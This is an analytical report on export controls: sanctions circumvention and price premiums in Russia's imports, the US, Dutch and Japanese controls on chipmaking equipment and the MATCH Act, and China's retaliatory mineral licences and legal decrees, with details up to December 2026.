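Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues (2024), in *Decision to leave*, avoided this problem by using Russian customs records that list the trademark on each shipment. A phone designed in California and assembled in China counts as Western in their data, wherever it was shipped from. They compared Western and neutral trademarks of the same product before and after March 2022. Direct sales of Western-branded goods fell by about 70 per cent. For industrial and dual-use goods, traders in neutral countries replaced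 about a fifth of the lost trade, and Russian buyers replaced another 23 to 40 per cent with neutral brands. Roughly half was therefore not replaced. Sales fell furthest for companies that announced a complete withdrawal from Russia, but middlemen handled a larger share of those companies' remaining sales.

Ito also looked for diversion by testing whether countries that bought more of a product from the EU sold more of it to Russia. The link was weak. For most countries and types of goods, 1 per cent more imports from the EU went with only 0.02 to 0.03 per cent more exports to Russia. KSE found that coalition companies produced 48.5 per cent of the military goods Russia imported from January to October 2023 (reported in Re:Russia, 2024). Both findings can be true because coalition companies' products can reach Russia without entering the EU, as when an American chip is packaged in Malaysia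 and sold through Hong Kong.

The routes also vary with the origin of the goods. In the KSE figures for all military goods, 38 per cent came through mainland China, 31 per cent through Hong Kong and 7 per cent through Turkey. For EU goods alone, the German research institute ifo found that Turkey was the main route, with 36 per cent, followed by China with 23 per cent, Hong Kong with 16 per cent and the United Arab Emirates with 10 per cent, according to Eunews (2026).

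Central Asia and the Caucasus attracted much attention because their trade grew so fast. Armenia's sales of restricted goods to Russia rose more than elevenfold from 2021 to 2023, but from a very low base. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov conclude that the extra Western exports to the region were a small fraction of the lost direct trade with Russia, though large for some products. Some of these goods never reached the region. An exporter could declare a shipment for Kyrgyzstan and send it by road across Russia, where it disappeared. *Economic Sanctions and Intermediated Trade* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this practice accounts for about half of the abnormal increase in EU and British exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan.

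### What Russia pays

Nearly every study finds that Russia pays more, but the studies measure different things. A study by the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies found that Chinese prices for controlled goods sold to Russia rose by 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024. The Moscow Times (2025) compares this with a 9 per cent rise for similar goods sold to other countries, whereas Fortune (2025) describes the 9 per cent as the increase charged by exporters outside China. In some cases higher prices account for the whole increase in the value of trade. Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* reports that Chinese sales of ball bearings to Russia grew by 76 per cent in value but shrank by 13 per cent in volume, which means that the average price doubled.

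The second edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) compares what Russia pays China per item with what China's other customers pay. Russia's premium reached about 300 per cent in 2025, meaning it paid about four times as much. But across all suppliers, its premium over world prices stayed below 50 per cent for most of the war, because other countries sold it some of the largest categories at or below world prices. The controls do not explain all of the 300 per cent premium, because Russia already paid China a premium in 2021 and may buy more expensive models within a category.

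Emlinger and Lefebvre find that high-priority goods from non-sanctioning countries became 122 per cent more expensive at the Russian border. They attribute the general rise in Russian import prices mainly to exporters' profit margins, but their estimates suggest that transport mattered at least as much for these goods. Exporters' prices rose by about 45 per cent, and the ratio of the border price to the export price rose by about 53 per cent (1.45 × 1.53 ≈ 2.22). The second increase covers freight and insurance, and perhaps undeclared payments to middlemen.

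### Closing the routes

The coalition then targeted the middlemen over the next few years. From September 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could put a company anywhere in the world on the Entity List for supplying the Russian military, which barred it from receiving foreign-made goods covered by American rules. By early 2024 BIS had listed more than 200 companies outside Russia for this. In August 2024 it extended the rule to the wider purchasing networks of Russia's arms industry and restricted software for machine tools. Listing stops a known trader, but new ones appear quickly. Chupilkin and colleagues found that almost a quarter of Russia's imports of sanctioned Western-branded goods came through combinations of product, brand and country that had never occurred before the war.

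Political pressure on transit countries had mixed results. The Moscow Times' *Sanctions Loophole Closed as Turkey Blocks Parallel Imports to Russia* (2023) reported that Turkish customs suddenly stopped sanctioned goods in transit to Russia in March 2023. Shipments resumed in April, according to JAMnews' *Chip up the sleeve*, and Turkey's total exports to Russia in 2023 were almost 90 per cent higher than in 2021.

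Threats against banks worked faster. In December 2023 President Biden authorised penalties on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. In July 2024 the US Treasury reportedly warned India's banking association. India's sales of electronic components and related goods to Russia, previously at most about $10 million a month, jumped to $137 million in August but fell to $7 million by September. A large bank needs access to dollars far more than it needs one exporter's business, whereas a small trading firm may have nothing to lose in the United States. The threat had less effect on China, whose sales continued, and the premium Russia paid did not rise immediately after Biden's order.

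The EU relied more on its own exporters. Since March 2024, their contracts to sell sensitive goods to buyers in most countries outside the coalition have had to include a clause forbidding resale to Russia. The EU also widened its export bans in early 2024. Before then, indirect exports were 13 to 24 per cent of the pre-war average, according to ifo. The institute's trade expert Feodora Teti says in osna.fm's *EU Military Goods Still Reach Russia via Third Countries, Study Finds* that the tighter bans reduced observable circumvention. Because the clause and the wider bans came so close together, it is not possible to tell from the trade data how much the clause contributed.

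None of these measures gave Beijing a reason to join. In *China's Support for Russia*, Deryugina and Shepotylo (2026) propose that the EU offer China better market access in stages if it verifiably ends its military-related support for Russia, and impose costs if it does not. The EU bought about $560 billion of Chinese goods in 2025, so it has leverage. They accept that China might retaliate but argue that the gain in security would be worth it.

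### American and European policy since 2025

The American controls were still in force in December 2025 and by then covered everything on the US control list, according to a legal guide on Mondaq (2025). But Washington has done less to update and enforce them. The long pause in additions to the Entity List also left new traders who supply Russia unlisted. Since January 2025 the Commerce Department has fined six firms a total of $5.6 million over exports to Russia, according to YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026). Congress has been more willing to act, and in July 2026 the Senate voted by a large majority for a bill to strengthen sanctions on Russia.

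The EU adopted its twentieth package of sanctions in April 2026, with measures against the arms industry, and its twenty-first in July. KSE Institute's *Sanctions and the Russian Economy* (2026) credits the year's measures with progress against circumvention, but finds that the war in Iran disrupted energy supplies too much for governments to take stronger action against Russian oil and gas. European governments can blacklist a trader in Hong Kong, but if an American company's chip is made in Asia and sold there, only the United States has clear legal authority over it.

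### Did the controls fail?

Reports suggest that Russia still obtains American chips despite the controls. YAC News describes a Russian Geran-4 drone, shot down near Kyiv, with American chips dated March 2026. Russia must have obtained them within months of manufacture, so it is not just using up old stocks. Russian companies have also bought more than €100 million worth of products from the American chip designer Nvidia since the invasion, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips*.

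Chips found in Russian drones show that the embargo leaks, but not how many more drones Russia would have built without it. Comparing imports with 2021 understates the effect, because a country at war wants more of these goods. If Russia would otherwise have bought 50 per cent more than in 2021, imports at half their pre-war level would be only a third of what it wanted, and even the 9 per cent fall in the earlier KSE study would mean a shortfall of almost 40 per cent. The assumed growth in demand is only an illustration, and the controls did not cause the whole shortfall, because financial sanctions, the risks of shipping to a country at war and companies' decisions to leave Russia also reduced trade.

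The shortfall may also have hurt civilian industry more than the army, which can claim scarce parts first. High prices do little to limit weapons production because a chip is a small part of a missile's cost, so Russia can pay four times the usual price and still build the missile. Akimitsu gives the same reason when discussing other chokepoints. Simola (2026), in *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia*, concludes that sanctions have limited the money and technology Russia has for the war but cannot replace direct support for Ukraine.

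Machine tools could have been a tighter constraint, since they determine how many weapons a factory can make. Before the war, Russia bought the great majority of its machine tools from coalition countries, which include the world's best producers. The governments added them to the common list only in early 2024, after Russia had turned to Chinese suppliers. They are the only tier on the list in which Russia's imports have grown.

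## Chipmaking equipment: the United States, Japan and the Netherlands

Nearly all makers of the most advanced chipmaking machines are American, Japanese or Dutch, so China has had no alternative supplier, whereas Russia could replace most Western machine tools with Chinese ones. The United States acted alone when it began restricting China's purchases in October 2022. Japan and the Netherlands joined in 2023 under a deal that the three governments never published. In December 2026 Congress was preparing to vote on a bill that would impose American controls on the two allies' companies unless their governments tightened their own restrictions.

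### Who makes the machines

A chip factory builds circuits in layers on a silicon wafer. For each layer, one machine deposits a thin film, another coats it with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto that coating. An etching machine then cuts the pattern into the film, and inspection machines look for defects.

American companies account for roughly 40 per cent of world sales of this equipment, Japanese companies about 30 per cent and Dutch companies a little under 20 per cent. Applied Materials and Lam Research, both American, are strongest in deposition and etching, where Japan's Tokyo Electron competes with them. Another American company, KLA, sells more than half of all inspection equipment. Tokyo Electron sells about 90 per cent of coating machines. The Dutch company ASML has a similar share of the lithography market, ahead of Japan's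 Nikon and Canon.

ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. It also makes nearly all of the best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, called immersion machines because they pass light through a film of water to sharpen the image. A factory without EUV can still print very fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times on an immersion machine, a technique called multi-patterning. This takes longer, and each extra exposure adds a risk of misalignment.

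If American companies, which supply 40 per cent of the equipment, stopped selling, the buyer's costs would rise by 29 per cent under the substitution formula in the first section, with σ at 3. If companies from all three countries, which together supply about 90 per cent, stopped selling, the cost would triple. These figures understate what a single country can do, because the formula treats all suppliers as rivals, whereas a factory needs every kind of machine. The Netherlands alone could keep EUV machines from China. The United States was weaker in etching and deposition, where a Chinese factory could often buy from Tokyo Electron instead.

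### A Dutch licence and an American rule

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to export an EUV machine to China, reportedly to SMIC, the country's largest chipmaker. American officials lobbied hard against the sale. The licence expired in 2019 before ASML had shipped the machine, and the Dutch government did not renew it. No EUV machine has gone to mainland China since. The Netherlands could block the export alone and under existing law, because no other country made EUV machines and they were already on the Wassenaar control list.

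The American rules of 7 October 2022 were much broader. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence for almost any American item going to a factory in China that made advanced chips. It defined these as processors at the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or better, working memory at 18 nanometres or less, and flash memory with at least 128 layers. BIS would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories and judge foreign-owned ones case by case. Samsung and SK Hynix, which make much of their memory in China, received temporary permission to continue. The rules also restricted parts for Chinese companies trying to build their own chipmaking machines.

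BIS also told Americans that they needed a licence to support advanced Chinese factories. Within days, American suppliers withdrew engineers from the Chinese flash-memory maker YMTC. ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers.

The United States had discussed joint controls with Japan and the Netherlands but acted before they did, so American companies bore the cost first. Lam Research told investors that it expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion of revenue in 2023. Tokyo Electron could legally take some of those orders, and ASML could keep selling immersion machines from the Netherlands as long as American content made up less than a quarter of their value.

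### The deal of January 2023

Dutch and Japanese officials reached an agreement with the White House in Washington on 27 January 2023. The three governments kept it secret, which made it easier for the Netherlands and Japan to tell Beijing that they were applying their own security policies. Outsiders can therefore judge the agreement only by the export rules that followed, which took effect in Japan in July and in the Netherlands in September.

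| | United States, from October 2022 | Japan, from July 2023 | Netherlands, from September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Almost any American item bound for an advanced factory, and a few deposition machines for all of China | 23 types of equipment, including cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography | Newer immersion machines and some deposition equipment |
| Destinations | China | All countries, with easier licensing for 42 partners | All countries outside the EU |
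| Named chipmakers | SMIC, and YMTC from December 2022 | None | None |
| Servicing by engineers | Licence needed at advanced factories | No comparable rule | No comparable rule |

Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports by type of machine, whereas the United States also restricted them by the factory that would use the machine. The difference mattered most for ASML's older immersion machines. The Dutch rule covered machines that align one layer of a chip with the next to within 1.5 nanometres. It did not cover two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. SMIC could therefore buy these without a Dutch licence and use multi-patterning to make chips well beyond the American threshold, in the same factories to which the American company Lam Research could not sell an etching machine.

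Japan and the Netherlands had narrower export control laws than the United States, as the section on the Wassenaar Arrangement describes, and their interests also differed from Washington's. China was one of the largest markets for both countries' toolmakers, and most of the chips it made were ordinary ones for cars and appliances, which neither government saw as a threat.

### Tightening the rules and exempting the allies

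BIS closed the gap for older immersion machines in October 2023 by claiming authority over the two ASML models whenever they were bound for an advanced Chinese factory and contained any American parts. The Dutch government did not contest this. Shortly before the end of 2023, it partly revoked a licence for newer machines, reportedly after an American request. In September 2024 it began requiring its own licences for the two older models, so ASML again applied to The Hague instead of Washington. In April 2025 it extended its controls to some measuring and inspection equipment.

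In December 2024 BIS added 140 companies to the Entity List, many of them Chinese toolmakers, and controlled 24 more types of equipment. Two new foreign direct product rules extended the controls to machines made abroad. BIS exempted 33 countries from those rules, including Japan and the Netherlands, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel.

As with the Russia controls of 2022, the exemption rewarded governments that had restrictions of their own, but this time the allies' restrictions were weaker than the American ones. ASML and Tokyo Electron could still sell unlisted machines to factories that American companies had to avoid, and could send engineers to maintain the machines. Washington tolerated this difference to keep the Dutch and Japanese governments cooperating, but the members of Congress who wrote the MATCH Act wanted to eliminate the difference.

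### What China bought

Chinese purchases of equipment rose sharply after the controls began. The first two columns use figures from SEMI, the equipment industry's trade association, and the third uses ASML's annual reports.

| Year | Equipment sales in China | China's share of world sales | ASML's sales in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $29.6 billion | 29% | €2.7 billion |
| 2022 | $28.3 billion | 26% | €2.9 billion |
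| 2023 | $36.6 billion | 34% | €7.3 billion |
| 2024 | $49.6 billion | 42% | €10.2 billion |

Some of this was stockpiling. Chinese customers' share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third, when the Dutch rule took effect. They had just over seven months between the deal and the rule to press for early deliveries. ASML said that it had filled fewer than half of its Chinese orders in earlier years and could catch up when other customers delayed theirs. Stockpiling and this backlog probably both contributed. Most of the machines were legal to sell and went to factories making older kinds of chip, which the Chinese state was subsidising heavily.

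The figures give only weak support to the fear of backfilling. Tokyo Electron's Chinese business grew from about a quarter of its sales in the year to March 2023 to about 44 per cent the following year. But Applied Materials' Chinese revenue also rose, from about $7.2 billion in its 2023 financial year to $10.1 billion in 2024. Demand was growing so fast that all the large suppliers gained. The House of Representatives' select committee on China found that five of them (the three American companies, ASML and Tokyo Electron) sold $38 billion of equipment there in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022. These totals could still hide backfilling at the advanced factories, where American companies were barred and their rivals were not.

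China's share of ASML's business has since fallen. China provided about a third of the company's machine sales in 2025, and ASML told investors to expect about 20 per cent of revenue from China in 2026, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Chinese factories had already stocked up, and demand for AI chips was raising ASML's sales elsewhere, so the smaller share does not necessarily mean that the controls had started to work.

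### What China can make

SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips before the October 2022 rules. The Canadian firm TechInsights, which takes chips apart to see how they were made, found one in a bitcoin-mining machine in July of that year. SMIC used immersion machines it had bought legally. In 2023 it made a more complex 7-nanometre processor for Huawei's phones. In December 2025 TechInsights found that a new Huawei phone contained a chip from SMIC's next process. It was denser than the 7-nanometre chips, but less dense than the 5-nanometre chips Taiwan's TSMC had been making since 2020. By December 2025 TSMC was starting to produce 2-nanometre chips.

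SMIC is still advancing, but it is more than five years behind TSMC and its cost per working chip is higher. In early 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 40 per cent of Huawei's newest AI processors worked, up from 20 per cent a year earlier. Production volume is the tighter limit. A senior American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, although this estimate calls for some caution because it comes from the government that runs the controls. Huawei's output is also a poor guide to what SMIC can make, because Huawei had obtained a large stock of AI processor dies from TSMC through an intermediary.

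Chinese memory makers have done better. YMTC passed the 128-layer threshold and kept developing newer products after its American suppliers left. In January 2025 TechInsights examined CXMT's memory chips and put them at 16 nanometres, finer than the 18-nanometre limit in the 2022 rules.

Chinese toolmakers have grown quickly in the parts of the market where they already had a product. Naura, the largest, increased its revenue from 14.7 billion yuan in 2022 to 29.8 billion in 2024. In late 2025, Reuters reported that the Chinese government was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. Foreign export controls made such a rule easier to impose, because chipmakers that relied on Lam Research or ASML could no longer be sure of getting spare parts.

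Lithography machines have been much harder to replace. Chinese companies were only testing their own immersion machines in 2025. Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The restriction on EUV machines, the only one that needed just the Netherlands, has therefore held longest. The controls on other equipment slowed Chinese chipmakers and raised their costs, but came too late to keep the main immersion machines out of China.

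### The MATCH Act

Supporters of tighter controls concluded that the coalition's weakness was the difference between American and allied rules. On 2 April 2026, Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, and ten colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), known as the MATCH Act. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* announced a companion bill, also with sponsors from both parties.

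#### Machines, factories and servicing

The original bill combined two kinds of control. The first would stop sales of certain machines to anyone in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba. It would apply to equipment that none of these countries could make in large volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The bill named several kinds that had to be on the list:

- all immersion lithography machines, however precisely they align layers
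- machines that make the vertical connections between stacked chips
- cryogenic etching machines, which cut deep holes at very low temperatures and are useful for flash memory
- machines that deposit cobalt, a metal used in very fine wiring

The second kind of control would cut off particular factories from almost everything. It would cover any factory in those countries that made advanced chips, and every facility of SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC, including those making older chips. It would also cover Chinese toolmakers and companies that had joint ventures or research agreements with any of these firms.

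Both kinds also covered servicing, which the bill defined to include installation, repair, software updates, training and remote advice on adjusting a process. The bill exempted existing foreign-owned factories in China, so Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC could keep their plants there running. This removed a likely source of opposition in South Korea and Taiwan.

#### The deadline for allies

American agencies would have had 60 days to list the machines and factories, and they were to start negotiating with the allies at once. After 150 days, they had to certify that every allied supplier country had matching controls or give Congress a list of those that did not. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking verifiable steps.

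If an ally still had not matched the controls, the United States would apply its own to machines exported from that country. It would claim jurisdiction over any machine that had any American content or contained a chip presumably designed or made with American technology, as practically every modern machine does. The agencies could also restrict the American components that ASML and the Japanese companies buy, which would be easier to enforce because those parts are shipped from the United States.

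If an ally later adopted the controls, the United States could lift its own for that ally. If the ally then weakened its rules, the agencies would have 60 days to restore the American controls. The act would expire after five years.

This resembles the offer that the United States made to its partners over Russia in 2022, but most of those partners already wanted to restrict trade with Russia. The MATCH Act would use the same approach on two governments that had considered stricter controls on China and decided against them.

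#### The sponsors' case

Senator Ricketts (2026) says the controls would apply uniformly to American and allied companies, so that neither would lose sales to the other. American toolmakers have an obvious interest in that, and a later version of the bill explicitly protects it by barring the agencies from using the extension in a way that harms American companies' technological lead over allied ones.

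FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of a hawkish Washington think tank, argues that gaps in Dutch and Japanese rules allowed Chinese chipmakers to import hundreds of older immersion machines and use them with multi-patterning to make advanced chips. Those machines need constant servicing by the engineers who built them. The group says that ending this service could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years.

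The first claim fits what TechInsights found in SMIC's chips. The second is less certain. YMTC kept producing after it lost its American engineers in 2022, though it could still get help from other suppliers and from Chinese firms. Lithography machines are harder to maintain than most, and only ASML has all the knowledge and spare parts needed to service them. Ending all servicing would probably reduce the output of advanced chips, but Chinese factories could delay the damage by using parts from machines that make older chips.

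#### Objections from the Netherlands and the EU

The Dutch government formally rejected the US MATCH Act on 18 November 2026, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Its main objection was about who decides on ASML's sales. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government called the bill's reach over those sales unacceptable between partners. Members of the Dutch parliament supported the government, and some wanted European measures to protect ASML.

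Five other EU states also objected. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said in early December that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation and not impose them on one another. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, and the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, promised to do everything they could to stop the bill, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

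The economic objection is easier to measure. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the act puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. If China provides a fifth of ASML's revenue, $9 billion would be all of its Chinese sales at a total revenue of $45 billion, so the estimate seems to be based on ASML losing nearly all of that business. This is an upper limit, and later versions of the bill allow some servicing, which could reduce the loss. The Netherlands would also be more exposed to retaliation from Beijing, which had already shown in the dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia how quickly it could disrupt European industry.

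ASML argues that a forced cutoff would speed up the development of Chinese machines, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a post on a Chinese news portal that cites the Taiwanese trade paper Digitimes. ASML has a commercial interest in saying so, but Naura's growth makes the argument plausible for etching and deposition. The argument is weaker for lithography, where China has been using state money to try to replace ASML for years. A stricter ban might bring Chinese lithography toolmakers more customers, but it could hardly make the effort more urgent.

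When lawmakers moved in July to add the MATCH Act and two measures on AI chips to the annual defense bill, China also objected, calling the plan a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

#### How Congress softened the bill

The sponsors began to loosen the terms within three weeks. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the bill in April, Baumgartner offered a replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). The committee approved the bill 36 to 8. An amendment dropped the blanket ban on cryogenic etching machines but left the core of the bill intact, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. In June Baumgartner proposed another version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules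 Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for inclusion in the defense bill.

| | Introduced in April 2026 | Proposed for the defense bill in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Policy on licences for machines | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Policy on licences for servicing | Denial | Licence needed, no set policy |
| Machines | Four kinds named, plus control-list entries | Control-list entries only |
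| Chinese companies | Five chipmakers, all toolmakers and their partners | Three chipmakers, all toolmakers and any other advanced factory |

With the full extension, an ally would have 300 days instead of 240, so the new deadline is less generous than it looks. The change to servicing matters more, because ASML, a Dutch company, would need US government permission to keep repairing its machines in restricted factories in China. An administration that wanted good relations with Beijing could grant that permission freely, and another could stop granting it without asking Congress.

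The June version no longer names Huawei and Hua Hong, but their factories would still be covered if they made advanced chips. The agencies also have to consult allies when choosing which machines to control, and they can keep their reports to Congress on allied controls confidential. Confidentiality would let an allied government tighten its rules quietly, as Japan and the Netherlands did in 2023. Under another clause, the act does not direct the agencies to impose controls that allied countries fail to match in practice. This protects American companies from being restricted alone, but an administration reluctant to confront its allies might also cite it as a reason to wait.

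#### The defense bill

Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers often attach measures that might not pass alone. The House approved its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). House and Senate leaders then had to agree on a joint text. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed.

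Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, still thought the MATCH Act was too broad and said that it might be delayed until 2027. But the joint text released on 8 December, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), included it. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, said that negotiators had softened the act but that it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical machines that China can currently buy (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026).

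Faisal says that the negotiators agreed to require American permission for servicing instead of banning it, which matches the June amendment. He gives the allies' deadline as 150 days, as in the original bill, but the April replacement and the June amendment both allowed 240 days.

When the joint text came out, neither chamber had voted on it, but the House could do so as early as that week. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington on 9 and 10 December to argue against the act. If the act became law, the Dutch government would have to choose between adopting controls it had publicly rejected and letting American officials decide what ASML could sell to China.

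## China's retaliation against participating countries

A government that restricts trade with China expects its own companies to lose some sales there. Beijing can add to those losses by withholding materials the companies need, punishing firms that obey the restriction, or closing its market to other products. In Clayton and colleagues' model, a country refuses any demand that would hurt it more than being cut off would. Retaliation increases the harm an ally suffers from joining a coalition, so Washington has to threaten or offer more to keep each ally in.

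China built most of its legal tools for retaliating against these countries after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. By then it already dominated the supply of several minerals.

### Licences for metals and rare earths

In July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its new rules for ASML, China announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In December 2024, the day after the United States added 140 companies to the Entity List, China banned most sales of both metals to American buyers, along with antimony and some very hard materials. Since April 2025, in response to American tariffs, China has also required licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in the strong magnets of electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's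 rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

Licences give officials more choices than a ban does. They can approve a carmaker's order, refuse an arms maker's, or delay every application while they negotiate with a foreign government. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that the controls have also given China much more detailed information about which companies depend on its products. Farrell and Newman described the same kind of information gathering in finance and called it the panopticon effect.

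In October 2025 China added five more rare earths to its export controls and, for the first time, claimed authority over goods made abroad. A foreign manufacturer would have needed a Chinese licence to ship certain products to a third country if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent or more of their value. The usual American threshold for foreign-made goods going to China is 25 per cent. Chinese officials could hardly have traced the magnets in every motor, but they could have refused further supplies to any company they caught breaking the rule. China suspended the rule before the threshold took effect.

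### Penalties for obeying foreign rules

China's unreliable entity list, created in 2020, lets it bar foreign companies from trading with or investing in China. China put 11 American entities on the list in April 2025, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). That month it also barred exports of dual-use items to 16 others, as Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports.

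Other laws are meant to make it illegal to comply with foreign restrictions. Under rules from 2021, the Commerce Ministry can forbid companies to follow a foreign measure. It first used this power on 2 May 2026, against American sanctions on five Chinese companies accused of trading in Iranian oil, according to *China Upgrades Countermeasure Toolbox* (2026), from the Chinese legal commentary CTILS.

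China's cabinet, the State Council, strengthened these powers in spring 2026 with two decrees. Under Decree 835, the Justice Ministry can declare that a foreign measure unlawfully applies outside the country that issued it. Nobody may then carry out the measure or help to do so. Chinese companies harmed by it can sue, and the government can put foreign firms on a "malicious entity list", freeze their assets and ban business with them. Lobbying for the measure may be enough to put a firm on the list, according to the law firm Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026). Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies can apply for a waiver, but their foreign parents apparently cannot.

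China's Decree 834 lets officials investigate foreign companies that break off normal business with Chinese partners. The law firm Debevoise thinks the decree could apply to a company that refuses a sale because of its own country's export controls. People in China who violate the resulting countermeasures can lose the right to leave the country.

A toolmaker with engineers in both Europe and China could therefore break one country's law by obeying another's. So far the risk is mostly hypothetical. By the end of November 2026, the Justice Ministry had used Decree 835 twice, against EU subsidy investigations into the scanner maker Nuctech and the online retailer JD.com. In *New rules on supply chain security and measures to counter extraterritorial jurisdiction*, Roberts, Zhang and Ke (2026) describe enforcement of China's earlier laws as deliberate and guided by geopolitics, though they see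 it spreading to ordinary commercial firms.

On 30 November 2026, three US agencies warned companies about these two decrees and four later ones. One of the four, Decree 842, makes it easier to challenge the legal protection of foreign chip designs, according to Stan's *US warns firms of six Chinese decrees* (2026). The agencies also warned that China could use Decree 834 to punish a company for moving away from a single Chinese supplier. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Warn China Decrees Raise Legal Risks for American Firms* (2026) points out that the decree's text encourages companies to diversify their supplies. Until officials settle in actual cases whether diversifying can be punished, a cautious company may delay it or do it without an announcement.

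### Excluding foreign vendors

China also restricts purchases from foreign suppliers. In May 2023 its internet regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from the American memory chip maker Micron, saying its products had failed a security review, but published no technical evidence. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix were the obvious companies to take over the sales. A month earlier, the Financial Times had reported that the US government was asking South Korea's government to discourage them from doing so.

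In November 2025 Reuters reported that China had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed. In June 2026 China restricted 46 American firms from selling to its government and put ten on its export control list, according to the South China Morning Post's *China adds 10 US firms to export control list, restricts 46 others* (2026).

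These exclusions resemble the Western bans on Huawei, and some of the security concerns behind them may be just as sincere. But they also bring customers to Chinese chipmakers that the state wants to build up, so China would have reasons to keep buying domestic AI chips even if the United States lifted its export controls. In a trade deal, China can much more easily offer to pause its mineral controls than to end these exclusions, because it earns money from selling the minerals.

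### The position in December 2026

Many of the Chinese measures aimed at the United States are on hold under a truce that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to in South Korea in autumn 2025. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China extended the initial one-year pause by only two months. The separate pause on the ban on metals exports runs slightly longer, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

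| Chinese measure | Introduced | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on most sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027; licences still needed |
| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users | December 2024 | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Trade and investment ban on 11 US entities | April 2025 | Suspended for two months from 10 November |
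| Ban on dual-use exports to 16 US entities | April 2025 | Suspended for two months from 10 November |
| Licences for five more rare earths and for foreign-made goods | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Decrees 834 and 835 | Spring 2026 | In force |

China is still adding controls. It proposed export controls on its own advanced chip designs in October 2026, and controls on legged robots take effect on 29 December, according to China Money Network's *China Decrees Put American Companies at Greater Risk, U.S. Warns* (2026).

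### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia is a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese group Wingtech. Its cheap, simple chips run airbags, lights and power systems in cars. Carmakers cannot replace them quickly because substitutes must first be certified as reliable enough. More than 70 per cent of Nexperia's chips are assembled, tested or packaged in China, according to *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* (Tan, 2026). Although the Dutch government had power over the headquarters, the Chinese government had power over a stage of production that most of the chips had to go through.

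The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, over evidence that it had helped the Chinese government acquire sensitive chip technology. Its subsidiary Nexperia was a separate company and could still buy American goods until late September 2025, when an American rule extended the restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries of listed companies.

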